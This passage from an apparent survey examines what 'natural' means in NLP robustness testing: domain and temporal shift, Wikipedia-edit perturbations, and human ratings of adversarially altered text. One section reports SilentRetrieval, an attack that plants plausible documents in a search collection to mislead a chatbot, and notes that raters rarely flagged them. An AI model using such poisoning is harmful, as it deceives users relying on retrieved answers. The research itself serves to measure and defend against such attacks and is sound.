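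A change of topic can have a similar effect. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a detector on nine domains and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had been left out once. In all ten rounds, the detector performed much worse on the omitted domain than on familiar ones. It also gave near-certain probabilities, at most 5% or at least 95%, for 99.4% of 10,000 samples.

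WILDS, an older benchmark, collects real-world shifts from several fields. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that models trained on one domain in WILDS were consistently much less accurate on others.

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the text's source more carefully. They started from SQuAD, a 2016 dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, in which every answer is a string of words from the passage. They built four new test sets, one each from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon product reviews. For each set, they matched SQuAD's passage lengths and gave online workers nearly the same instructions for writing questions.

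They then tested more than 100 models and scored their answers with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average drop in F1 points.

| Source of the passages | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The researchers answered the questions themselves after practising on 500 others, so they were better prepared than ordinary readers. Their scores fell only slightly on the new questions, which suggests that these were not much harder for people.

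The models' scores could also have fallen because developers had spent years tuning their models to the old test. Miller and colleagues therefore split the difference in error between the old test set S and a new one S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is the model's error, and D and D′ are the larger bodies of text that the two test sets are drawn from. The first bracket measures tuning to the old test, the second measures the distribution shift, and the third measures luck in drawing the new sample. On the new Wikipedia passages, where D and D′ are nearly the same, scores differed from the old ones by only 1.5 points on average, so tuning and luck cannot explain most of the drops in score on Reddit and Amazon.

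The passages are found text, with small exceptions such as links in Reddit posts that the researchers replaced with a marker, but the workers wrote the questions for the dataset. Reddit differs from Wikipedia in its medium, topics and writers, so it is impossible to say which difference caused the 14-point fall. The models are from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the falls is of historical interest.

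### Text from another year

Thomas and colleagues measured the effect of time on its own. They trained a separate small language model on each year's web text and tested it on every year. To correct for years that are simply harder to predict, they calculated the excess loss:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

When a model was trained on text from one year and tested on text from another, its excess prediction error grew steadily with the gap between the years. The error grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. This matters in practice because models in use process text newer than their training data.

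Some of this drift comes from the way people collect text. The three web collections in the study all draw on Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and changed most sharply in 2017, when the archive widened its coverage. A shift in the data may therefore come from newly archived websites, even if nobody changed how they write.

However, people's writing changes over time. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) simulated detectors of AI-written text that had learned from human writing of 2010. The detectors increasingly mislabeled human writing from the following decade as AI-written.

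Later text isn't always harder. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's 2026 model family, on questions about news articles and on predicting which papers a scientific article cites. Both versions did better on later news and worse on later science. Across 19 openly released models and 12 datasets, the score on the most recent year was the best predictor of the next year's score. Predicting from that score alone gave an average error about a third lower than predicting from the average of all earlier years.

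### Prompts from different users

Prompts that people have sent to chatbots are one source of found text for testing language models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses WildChat, a collection of prompts sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024.

Seegmiller and Preum trained two copies of the same open model. They trained one on prompts from an earlier period, another group of users or another place. They trained the other, the "oracle", on the same kind of prompts as those in the test, but not on the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave the better answer. They repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in 192 settings.

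They also measured how far the prompts had shifted, using a score called MAUVE that compares two collections of text. A score near 1 means the collections are similar, and random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| What differed | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle (%) | Beat the oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44 | 37 |
| User group | 0.61 | 87 | 2 |
| Place | 0.05 | 88 | 1 |

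Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as an average loss of 73%, meaning that the judge preferred the oracle's answer in 73% of comparisons. This is not a 73% fall in performance, since the losing answer may have been only slightly worse.

The results for user groups are also strange, because these prompts had shifted less than the prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high. One likely reason is that in the tests across periods, the oracle was trained on the earlier months as well as the later ones, so the two copies shared much of their training data. Another possible reason is that frequent users often reuse a template, so an oracle trained on their prompts may have been trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

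Still, measuring the shift is better than assuming it. Seegmiller and Preum complain that earlier studies only assumed it, and *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two test sets differ from what the models had learned. This assumption is risky for models whose training data may include much of the public web.

### Effective robustness

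A model can do well on shifted data just because it is more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of model A, which scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on shifted data, and model B, which scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 points on the shifted data, while A's drops by 5.

To separate robustness from general accuracy, they tested 78 ordinary image classifiers on both kinds of data and fitted a line through the results. The line gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is how far it lies above or below that expectation:

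ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 70% on the shifted test, and those that score 90% usually score 80%. A's effective robustness is then 75 − 70 = +5 points, and B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A training method can have positive effective robustness and still make a model less accurate on both standard and shifted data. Suppose a method lowers an ordinary model's standard accuracy from 80% to 70% and its shifted accuracy from 70% to 65%. If ordinary models with 70% standard accuracy score 60% on the shifted data, the new model's effective robustness is +5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes, which is −5 points in this example.

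The measure depends on finding a fair line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that a single standard test may favour models trained on data similar to it, and proposes using several that together cover what all the models have learned. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) found that standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy within certain groups of language models, such as those that learn a task from examples in the prompt, so a line fitted to one group may be wrong for another.

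### Whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over

Synthetic tests would be a convenient substitute for found data if they predicted the same results. Taori and colleagues checked this on 204 image models by comparing effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of a standard image test, with robustness to two kinds of synthetic change. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and simulated fog, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 0 means no relationship.

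These figures are averages over many corruptions and attacks. Some individual tests, such as brightness and blur, were more closely related to this kind of shift, but none predicted robustness to it consistently. Training against attacks also helped with tiny differences between neighbouring video frames, though it usually lowered overall accuracy. Some methods designed for synthetic changes helped considerably on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. For images, then, the usual synthetic scores predicted robustness to natural shift poorly, but methods designed for synthetic changes sometimes improved it.

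BOSS, a well-known benchmark from 2023, studies shifts in text. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), it covers five tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering, and pairs one large standard dataset per task with three shifted ones. Another survey, *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), reports BOSS's main result, that models with better standard performance tend to be more robust to the shifts.

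The BOSS result agrees with the finding from image research that standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy. It doesn't show whether a score on synthetic typos or synonyms predicts a score on found text. BOSS also isn't purely a test of found text, because one of its shifted datasets, Dynasent, contains examples that its creators collected specifically to mislead models.

Belinkov and Bisk's translation study is more relevant, since training on simulated typos did not help with real misspellings. But they used a program to insert those misspellings, so their result also provides little evidence about found text.

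### Replacing passages with other Wikipedia revisions

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, found a way to get pairs of texts without writing any changes themselves. Wikipedia stores every version of every article, and many reading tests use Wikipedia passages. Their program works as follows:

1. It downloads the history of each article and compares neighbouring versions.
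2. When an editor has changed a paragraph, it keeps the earlier and the later version, provided both are longer than 500 characters.
3. It looks for the earlier version among the passages of a reading test and replaces it with the later one.
4. It keeps the passage only if, for at least one question, all the reference answers still appear in the new version.

The questions and reference answers stay the same. Both versions are found text, because the editors were changing an encyclopedia rather than testing a model, and the researchers only chose which version to show.

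Wu and colleagues used nine datasets and 42 models. The edits did little damage to performance on the full sets made from two versions of SQuAD. The 16 models of an older type, which mark the answer in the passage, all lost some performance overall. The largest fall was 3.06% of the original score, on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Newer language models had similar results, except Falcon-7B, which fell by 5.38% on SQuAD 2.0. A few scores rose slightly.

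The other seven datasets showed larger effects on 13 openly released language models. The average fall ranged from 3.89% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to 22.24% on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. An edit that adds an item to a list or corrects a number can change the result of a calculation, so the DROP figure calls for caution. Wu and colleagues had human readers check whether answers were still correct, but only for SQuAD 2.0.

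They also looked for what made an edit harmful, comparing 210 pairs of passages where at least one older model had gone from right to wrong with 244 pairs where every older model had stayed right. The size of the edit hardly mattered, and the kinds of edit were much the same in both groups, so even edits meant to improve the prose could cause errors. The position of the edit did matter. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the answerable cases where the models stayed right, but in only 34.5% of those where a model failed.

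### Choosing items because models failed

To see whether newer models share the older models' weaknesses, Wu and colleagues built two challenge sets, keeping only the questions on which at least one older model had gone from right to wrong. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.16% to 85.9% on the first set, a drop of about 17 of 234 questions, and from 80.09% to 75.11% on the second, about 22 of 442.

GPT-4o wasn't used to choose the questions, so its drops in performance are evidence that a stronger model shares some of the older models' failures. They don't measure how often an ordinary Wikipedia edit will cause it to answer wrongly.

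Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. After the passages are edited, it gets 40 of those 900 wrong but answers 30 that it had missed, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 89%. If a researcher keeps only the 40 new errors, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to zero. Every passage is still genuine, but the sample no longer represents edits in general. A second model that answered all 40 correctly before the edits and misses 10 afterwards will appear to lose 25 percentage points, even if the edits helped it just as often on the discarded questions.

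Llama-3.1-8B's score rose by 0.39% on the full set from SQuAD 2.0 but fell by 9.59% on the challenge set from the same source.

For each pair of passages, Wu and colleagues also checked which direction of change caused more failures among the older models, and called the easier version the "original". The "perturbed" passage in a challenge set can therefore be the earlier revision, in which case an edit that made the passage easier for the models is counted in reverse, as a change that made it harder. This is a reasonable way to find difficult pairs, but the results no longer describe how model performance changes as articles develop.

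The same problem affects their experiments on training. They retrained six of the older models with edited passages added to the training data, and most of the models' scores then fell less on the challenge sets. DeBERTa-large's drop on the first set shrank from 15.16% to 11.23%. Training on synthetic changes, such as swapped letters and synonyms, also helped, sometimes more than training on real edits. This contrasts with Belinkov and Bisk's result and suggests that training on synthetic changes can help models handle natural ones.

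But the questions were chosen partly because the models had failed on them before retraining, so a retrained model that just made different mistakes would look more robust on them. Researchers could rule this out by retraining the models on the clean data alone, or by testing them on edits chosen without regard to whether models failed on them.

### Vandalism

Wu and colleagues count Wikipedia vandalism as natural too. In one of their examples, a passage said that Jacksonville, Florida, suffered from urban sprawl after World War II, and a vandal changed the number of the war. The question asks what the city suffered from after World War I, which the original passage doesn't say. Two models correctly called the question unanswerable when given the original passage, but answered "rapid urban sprawl" when given the vandalized one.

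The vandalised passage is natural in the found sense because the vandal wanted to spoil an article, not test a model. It need not be natural in any other sense, since vandalism can be gibberish and readers may notice it at once. It also doesn't always harm models' performance. Wu and colleagues found cases where it led models to the right answer.

Whether to include vandalism depends on what the test is for. Systems that process live Wikipedia pages will sometimes encounter it, but it is rare in checked versions.

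### Edits that change the answer

Wikipedia editors often change facts, and an edit can remove or alter the information needed to answer a question. Wu and colleagues' program checks only whether the words of the reference answer still appear somewhere in the passage. Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, and an editor corrects this to "It opened in 1935 and replaced a bridge from 1932." The passage still contains "1932", but that is no longer the year the bridge opened. The test will mark the correct answer, "1935", as wrong.

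To find out how common such cases were, two people answered the questions for the 210 failures using only the edited passages, and a third settled their disagreements. They reached the reference answer in 86% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as valid. In the other 14%, or about 30 cases, the model's "failure" may not have been an error. Such cases could be less common among all edits, because an edit that changes the correct answer is especially likely to be counted as a failure.

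New information can also make a question harder without changing its answer. For the question of which Goldman Sachs chief executive attended the University of Chicago, the reference answer is Jon Corzine. A revision of the passage added more alumni, including a former Goldman Sachs chief operating officer who later ran another firm, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B changed their answer to him. The revised passage still identifies Corzine as chief executive, so the edit is valid and the models misread the passage.

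### "Natural adversarial examples"

In image research, Hendrycks and colleagues collected real photographs that fool classifiers and called them natural adversarial examples. According to Taori and colleagues, Hendrycks's team built the set, ImageNet-A, by downloading many labelled pictures from sites such as Flickr and keeping only those that one model, ResNet-50, misclassified.

Nobody altered the pictures, so they are natural in the found sense. They are not adversarial examples as defined earlier, because those are perturbed inputs. But in both cases, somebody picked the inputs because a model gets them wrong.

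The selection clearly affected the results. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the standard test scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's level, each further point of standard accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues did not see this sudden change in slope on sets that were not filtered by model failure. On those sets, the initial drops in accuracy were smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly. They conclude that filtering of this kind doesn't necessarily produce a harder shift.

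They point to a similar case in language research. SWAG, a test of commonsense inference, also filtered its items against existing models. When the test appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. The items' difficulty for one generation of models was a poor guide to their difficulty for the next.

### "Natural robustness" in regulation and in a product

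The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness throughout their lifecycle. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act for giving no measures or thresholds. It divides robustness into adversarial and natural, and says that natural robustness "is also called distribution shift". This is their reading of the research literature, and the Act doesn't define the term that way.

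Tamponi and colleagues describe natural perturbations as changes that occur spontaneously where a system is used, such as noise. This description is broader than found data. Noise from a dirty camera lens fits it, but noise that a researcher adds to a stored photograph is a synthetic shift in Taori and colleagues' terms. Vandalism is also hard to classify because it is intentional, which doesn't sound spontaneous, but Tamponi and colleagues reserve "adversarial" for changes designed to mislead the model.

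*The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the label "natural perturbations" for both kinds of test, including the real-world shifts in WILDS and typos that software inserts.

IBM's documentation for evaluating language models includes a *Natural Robustness metric* that involves no distribution shift. The software takes a sample of test records, five by default, and generates altered versions of each by changing punctuation and capital letters, adding typos and paraphrasing the text. It then compares the model's responses to these versions with its response to the unaltered record. This is closest to the human-like sense of "natural", although IBM gives no evidence that people make these changes at the same rate as the software.

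The documentation also contradicts itself. It defines the score as the share of changes that alter the response, but describes a score near 1 as robust. If 3 of 20 changes alter the response, the score is 0.15, which would indicate a sensitive model on that scale. IBM presumably means the share of changes that leave the response the same, which would be 0.85.

Even with that correction, the metric measures only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would get a perfect score. The metric could cover changes such as the typos in sentence (3) and the rewording in sentence (4), but not the move from standard English to the dialect in sentence (5), because it compares each record only with altered copies of itself.

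## Whether the four meanings can be measured separately

A researcher could report four results for an altered text, one for each meaning of "natural", instead of calling the text natural. This works only if each property can vary while the others stay the same, each can be measured, and raters judge each one separately.

### The five sentences against the four meanings

The table below applies the four meanings to the five test sentences. "Unnoticed" has two columns because a reader may see the altered text alone or alongside the original. The entries about readers are predictions from the definitions, not survey results.

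| Sentence | Fluent? | Unsuspected when shown alone? | Unnoticed next to the original? | Human-like change? | Found text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The food was gargantuan" | Fairly | Probably not | No | Hardly | No |
| 2. Cyrillic "а" in "great" | Yes, on screen | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No |
| 3. "graet" and "freindly" | Less than the original | Probably, though readers see the errors | No | Yes | No |
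| 4. "Both the food and the service were excellent" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5. "scran was class n the staff were sound" | Depends on the rater's dialect | Depends on the reader's dialect | No original to compare | No change to judge | Yes |

Sentences (3) and (4) differ mainly in fluency. Sentences (2) and (4) are both fluent, and neither should make a reader suspicious when shown alone. But people often reword a review as in (4) and hardly ever type a Cyrillic letter in an English word as in (2). Sentences (1) and (2) are both at least fairly fluent and contain changes that customers rarely make, but only (1) is likely to make a reader suspicious. Sentence (4) would count as found text if a customer had posted the same words.

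The four properties are distinct, but they can be correlated in practice. For example, an attack that garbles sentences will usually make them both less fluent and more suspicious. If a study includes only such attacks, the results can't show which of the two its raters were responding to.

### What records show and what readers must judge

Whether a text is found and whether a person or a program changed it are facts about its history, which researchers learn from records such as the log of an experiment or the source of a dataset. Raters can only guess from the words, and they often guess wrong. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers said that a computer had altered 21.43% of the unaltered reviews.

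A review site records when a customer posted a review, but usually not whether a chatbot wrote it. This gap is unlikely to have affected Dyrmishi and colleagues, who took their reviews from collections published between 2005 and 2015.

Measuring fluency and suspicion requires readers' judgments. Researchers can use perplexity or other automatic scores to estimate fluency, but only after checking those scores against people's judgments. The suspicion rate always has to come from readers, because it is defined as a share of their answers.

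Researchers can measure whether a change is human-like by counting how often people make it in a large collection of writing, as Le and colleagues did with respelled words. Asking readers whether a person wrote the text is quicker, but it measures only whether they suspect a machine wrote it. They could reject an odd phrase that a customer really wrote, or accept a machine's smooth rewording.

### How 378 readers judged altered reviews

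Dyrmishi and colleagues put several of these questions to 378 adults, more than in any earlier study they list. They ran nine word-substitution attacks against models that label film and business reviews as positive or negative. The study used more than 3,000 texts, none longer than 50 words.

The questionnaire told readers that a program alters a text by replacing some words with others. In the first part, each reader saw ten texts one at a time. Five were altered and five were untouched versions of other reviews. For each text, the reader:

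1. labelled the sentiment as positive or negative;
2. said whether the text respected grammar rules;
3. rated how clear the meaning was, from 1 (not clear) to 4 (very clear);
4. chose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered";
5. marked the words that seemed modified, if the answer to the previous question was "computer-altered".

Readers then saw four more altered texts. They first had to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. Afterwards they saw each text next to its original and said whether the change had added grammar errors and whether it had preserved the meaning.

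| | Altered texts | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the expected label (%) | 71.86 | 88.78 |
| Readers suspected a computer (%) | 60.33 | 21.43 |
| Average clarity (1 to 4) | 2.60 | 3.44 |

The first row shows validity. Readers gave an unexpected label to 28.14% of the altered texts, but also to 11.22% of the originals. The attacks therefore account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement, and the rest probably comes from ambiguous reviews, careless answers or mistakes in the datasets' own labels.

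Validity and suspicion varied separately across attacks. Readers gave the expected label to 87.5% of the texts from an attack called IGA and only 55.4% of those from BAE, which is close to guessing. But they also suspected more of IGA's texts (59.1%) than of BAE's (50.6%). Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.09. The comparison is limited because nine attacks are few, and because IGA never changed more than 20% of the words while BAE could change up to 40%. Still, the figures give no reason to treat a text as valid because readers didn't suspect it.

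Readers can suspect a text without knowing which words were altered. The readers marked only 45.28% of the altered words in texts they suspected, and found 52.38% when they knew how many to look for.

The overall suspicion rate also depends on how heavily the attacks changed the texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues aimed for a mix of light and heavy changes, but just over a quarter of the judgments in the first part were about texts with 35% to 40% of their words replaced. Suspicion rose with the share of words changed, so the overall rate of 60.33% is probably too high for an attack that usually changes one word in ten.

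### Why a suspicion rate needs a baseline

Readers who suspected that 60.33% of altered texts and 21.43% of original texts had been altered would be right 69.5% of the time if shown equal numbers of each. This is almost the same as the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler, so the larger study confirms the smaller one on this measure.

Accuracy still depends partly on how readily a reader suspects anything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this readiness from the ability to tell the texts apart. It assumes that every text gives the reader some impression of artificiality. The impressions from originals follow one bell curve, and those from altered texts follow a second curve of the same width, shifted to the right. The reader answers "computer-altered" when the impression passes a personal threshold. The sensitivity, written d′, is the distance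 between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the suspicion rate for altered texts, F is the rate for originals, and z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. z(0.6033) is about 0.26 and z(0.2143) is about −0.79, so d′ is about 1.05. A d′ of 0 would mean that readers could not tell altered texts from originals. The result is approximate because it pools the answers of readers with different thresholds for suspicion.

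A cautious reader might suspect only 30% of altered texts and 5.8% of originals. This suspicion rate is half the study's, and the reader's accuracy is only about 62%, but d′ is still about 1.05. The cautious reader can tell altered texts from originals just as well but needs stronger evidence before calling a text suspicious.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people with professional English were more accurate at detecting altered text than native speakers or people with limited English. They base this on how often each group suspected altered text, which was 64.6%, 57.0% and 54.8% respectively. The professional group may just have been more likely to suspect any text, and we can't rule that out without knowing how often each group suspected the originals.

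### Clear texts aroused much less suspicion

Suspicion fell steeply as clarity rose. The table shows how many of the altered texts readers suspected at each clarity rating.

| Clarity of meaning | Suspected (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 (not clear) | 86.8 |
| 2 (barely clear) | 75.7 |
| 3 (almost clear) | 56.7 |
| 4 (very clear) | 25.5 |

Readers suspected the clearest altered texts only slightly more often than they suspected original texts overall. Clarity is close to readability, a part of fluency, so at least one part of fluency was strongly related to suspicion in this study.

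The relationship between clarity ratings and judgments of who wrote the text may be real, since a garbled sentence gives a reader good reason to suspect a program. The instructions would have strengthened it, because they described a program that swaps words, and an out-of-place word often makes the meaning unclear. But the same reader rated clarity immediately before judging who wrote the text, and someone who has just given a sentence a low mark may be inclined to give it another. The study can't show how much of the relationship comes from the texts and how much from the order and grouping of the questions.

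### An open question about the grammar answers

Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors do not explain suspicion. They even report that readers were more likely to see errors in texts they took to be original. This would be strong evidence that people judge fluency and suspicion separately, but the answers may have been coded in reverse.

The printed questionnaire asks whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" should mean that the reader found no errors. In the paper's results, however, "yes" appears to mean that the reader found errors. It is therefore unclear whether the percentages show how often readers found errors or how often they found none.

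| Reader's answer | Suspected (%) | Meaning in the printed questionnaire | Meaning the results appear to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 44.6 | No grammar errors | Grammar errors |
| No | 73.0 | Grammar errors | No grammar errors |
| Not sure | 63.6 | Not sure | Not sure |

If readers saw the question as printed and "yes" had its ordinary meaning, they suspected 73.0% of the texts with bad grammar and 44.6% of those with good grammar. Suspicion would then be more common when the grammar was bad, which would reverse the paper's conclusion.

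Other figures in the paper also fit a reversal. When readers saw only the altered texts, BERTAttack had the lowest reported share of texts with errors (23.7%), but when they saw both versions, it had the highest share with added errors (55.4%). CLARE had the highest share with errors (53.8%) and the lowest share with added errors (16.4%). Across all nine attacks, the two measures have a correlation of about −0.9. This is surprising, because attacks that add more errors should normally leave more errors in the text. It would make sense if the first measure were really the share of grammatically correct texts.

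The paper also reports that as an attack changed more words, readers found fewer errors and a grammar checker found more. Reversing the coding would remove this conflict too.

None of this proves a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that the two grammar measures cannot be compared directly because they come from different texts and settings. The printed questionnaire may also summarise the question rather than give the wording readers saw. People could also reasonably take bad grammar as a sign of a human author.

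Until someone checks the coding of the released answers against the exact wording that readers saw, the study is not good evidence that grammar and suspicion are unrelated.

### Rewrites with better grammar that people found less natural

A translation study gives more direct evidence that people can rate grammar and naturalness differently. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite English texts to make them harder for programs to translate. GRPO is a training method in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns to favour those with the highest reward. Here, the reward was higher for rewrites that were hard to translate and for those that software scored as more grammatical.

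Ten native German speakers with advanced English then rated the original texts, rewrites by the untrained model and rewrites by the trained one. They scored grammaticality and naturalness separately on sliders from 1 to 100. The study defined naturalness as the likelihood that a human would write the text. The human ratings cover a sample of 50 texts, while the automatic scores in the table cover the whole benchmark.

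| Measure | Original | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors per text, by software | 3.45 | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| Naturalness, by a language model (0–100) | 81.97 | 91.75 | 87.22 |
| Grammaticality, by people (1–100) | 69.75 | 74.79 | 67.13 |
| Naturalness, by people (1–100) | 67.10 | 64.43 | 60.01 |

The trained model seemed to improve both grammar and naturalness on the automatic measures, but people rated its texts 7.1 points lower than the originals for naturalness and 2.6 points lower for grammaticality. One of its rewrites begins "Meghan's gone all high-end hip", which breaks no obvious rule of grammar but seems unlikely to appear in a newspaper.

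The automatic measures had two weaknesses. Zogaj and colleagues trained the rewriter partly with the same grammar checker that later counted its errors, so it could have learned to avoid only the errors that the checker detects. They also used the rewriter's base model to judge naturalness, and that model may have given higher scores to phrasing like its own.

The untrained model's rewrites are the most useful case for separating the meanings. People rated them 5.0 points higher than the originals for grammaticality but 2.7 points lower for naturalness. A single rating of "naturalness and grammar" might have hidden both differences. However, the naturalness gap is small enough to be chance with only ten raters, and the raters were not native speakers of the language they judged.

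The raters also saw all three versions on one screen, each with its German translation, and scored the translations in the same sitting. This makes the versions easier to compare, but a bad translation may have influenced a rater's view of the English text. The originals scored only 67.10 for naturalness, so a drop of 7 points starts well below the top of the scale.

### Four separate ratings that moved together

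In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) asked ten people with experience in NLP research to rate 600 documents that an attacker might plant in a search collection to mislead a chatbot. They used a scale from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility and suspiciousness. Plausibility meant that a document looked factual to a reader, whether or not it was true. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4.

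The documents came in four groups of 150. One group was harmless, and the others came from Qian's new attack and two older ones.

| Documents | Fluency | Coherence | Plausibility | Suspiciousness | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 4.52 | 4.41 | 4.38 | 1.42 | 7.3 |
| SilentRetrieval | 4.03 | 3.84 | 3.71 | 1.94 | 14.7 |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 2.96 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 56.7 |
| Older attack with no fluency limit | 1.87 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 4.24 | 83.3 |

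The groups' average scores fall in the same order on all four ratings, but that doesn't show that the ratings measure the same thing. The older attacks produced text that was worse in several ways at once, so it would have ranked last on any sensible rating. To test whether the raters kept the questions apart, one would need to compare the four scores on documents that are fluent but implausible, or plausible but badly written.

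Separate ratings are still useful. For the new attack, the largest gap from the harmless documents was in plausibility (0.67 points) and the smallest was in fluency (0.49). Measuring only fluency would have slightly understated how different the attack documents seemed to readers. However, these ratings come from raters who each answered all four questions.

Raters flagged 14.7% of the new attack's documents and 7.3% of the harmless ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.064). Qian rightly warns that this result does not prove the two kinds of document are indistinguishable. A larger study might well confirm the difference.

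### One task or several

The way researchers collect ratings can create a relationship between two qualities. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) tested this with programs that turn a list of facts into a sentence. The researchers took 100 outputs from each of three programs and had three online workers rate each output for naturalness, informativeness and overall quality.

In one version of the experiment, workers saw the list of facts and rated all three qualities in a single task. In the other, each quality had its own task, and workers rating naturalness did not see the facts. The researchers used three rating methods:

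- a scale from 1 to 6;
- magnitude estimation, in which workers give each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence, such as twice the number if it seems twice as good;
- RankME, in which workers do the same for all the competing sentences at once.

The table shows the correlation between the ratings for naturalness and quality.

| Rating method | One joint task | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
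| Scale from 1 to 6 | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 |

Scores for naturalness and quality rose and fell together when workers rated both in one task, but not when they rated them separately. In the paper's joint task with the six-point scale, agreement between workers was close to zero, at 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality, so the sentences themselves can't be the main reason the two scores were related. More likely, each worker formed a general impression and gave similar marks to both qualities.

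Very noisy ratings can produce a correlation near zero even when the qualities being rated are related. On the six-point scale, agreement about naturalness was still only 0.12 in the separate task. The RankME result is more convincing because agreement rose to 0.42 for naturalness and 0.68 for quality. As a rough guide, the correlation between two noisy scores can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For RankME, that limit is √(0.42 × 0.68), or about 0.53, so the ratings could have shown a clear relationship if one existed.

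However, Novikova and colleagues told workers that overall quality included fluency, and they treat naturalness as another name for fluency, so ratings of quality and naturalness should be somewhat related. In the separate tasks, quality correlated strongly with informativeness instead, at 0.74 with RankME. Workers who could see the facts may have judged quality mainly by whether the sentence covered those facts. The experiment also hid the facts from the other group when it separated the questions, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the separation alone.

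The method has had some influence. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, a 2019 report on a competition between text-generation programs, describes collecting ratings of naturalness and quality separately to keep the correlation between them low. The three rating studies of altered text described above each had the same people answer every question about a text, so they would have been more informative with the same precaution.

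### The same name for different questions

Separate tasks do not help if their questions are unclear. Novikova and colleagues measured naturalness by asking whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence. This is close to the human-like sense of "natural", but the paper equates naturalness with fluency. A native speaker could have typed "The food was graet", so raters could score that sentence differently for human-likeness and fluency.

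Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined how common such mismatches are. They collected 165 papers in which people evaluated texts, published between 2000 and 2019 in two conference series on language generation. The papers contained 478 evaluations and used 204 names for the qualities they measured. After comparing definitions and questions, the researchers counted only 71 distinct qualities.

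Papers used "fluency" least consistently, with 15 different meanings, including grammaticality, readability, likeness to human writing, and several combinations of these. "Naturalness" had six meanings. Just over half of the papers defined none of the qualities they measured, and for 311 of the 478 evaluations, the papers did not report the question that raters answered.

To sort the evaluations, Howcroft and colleagues wrote their own definitions. Four of them bear directly on altered text:

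- **Fluency:** the text flows well and is not a series of unconnected parts.
- **Grammaticality:** the text has no grammatical errors.
- **Naturalness:** a native speaker would be likely to use the text in that context.
- **Humanlikeness:** a human could have produced the text.

Under these definitions, a rater might judge sentence (1) humanlike but not natural. A person could write that the food was gargantuan, perhaps as a joke about portion sizes, but few customers are likely to.

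These counts are approximate. When the researchers tested an earlier version of their instructions, nine annotators working alone reached an agreement of only 0.12 on which quality an evaluation measured, and annotators working in pairs reached 0.19. The researchers revised the instructions again before the final count, but the exact count of 15 meanings still depends on difficult decisions. The papers also concern generated text in general, so the counts may differ for robustness tests.

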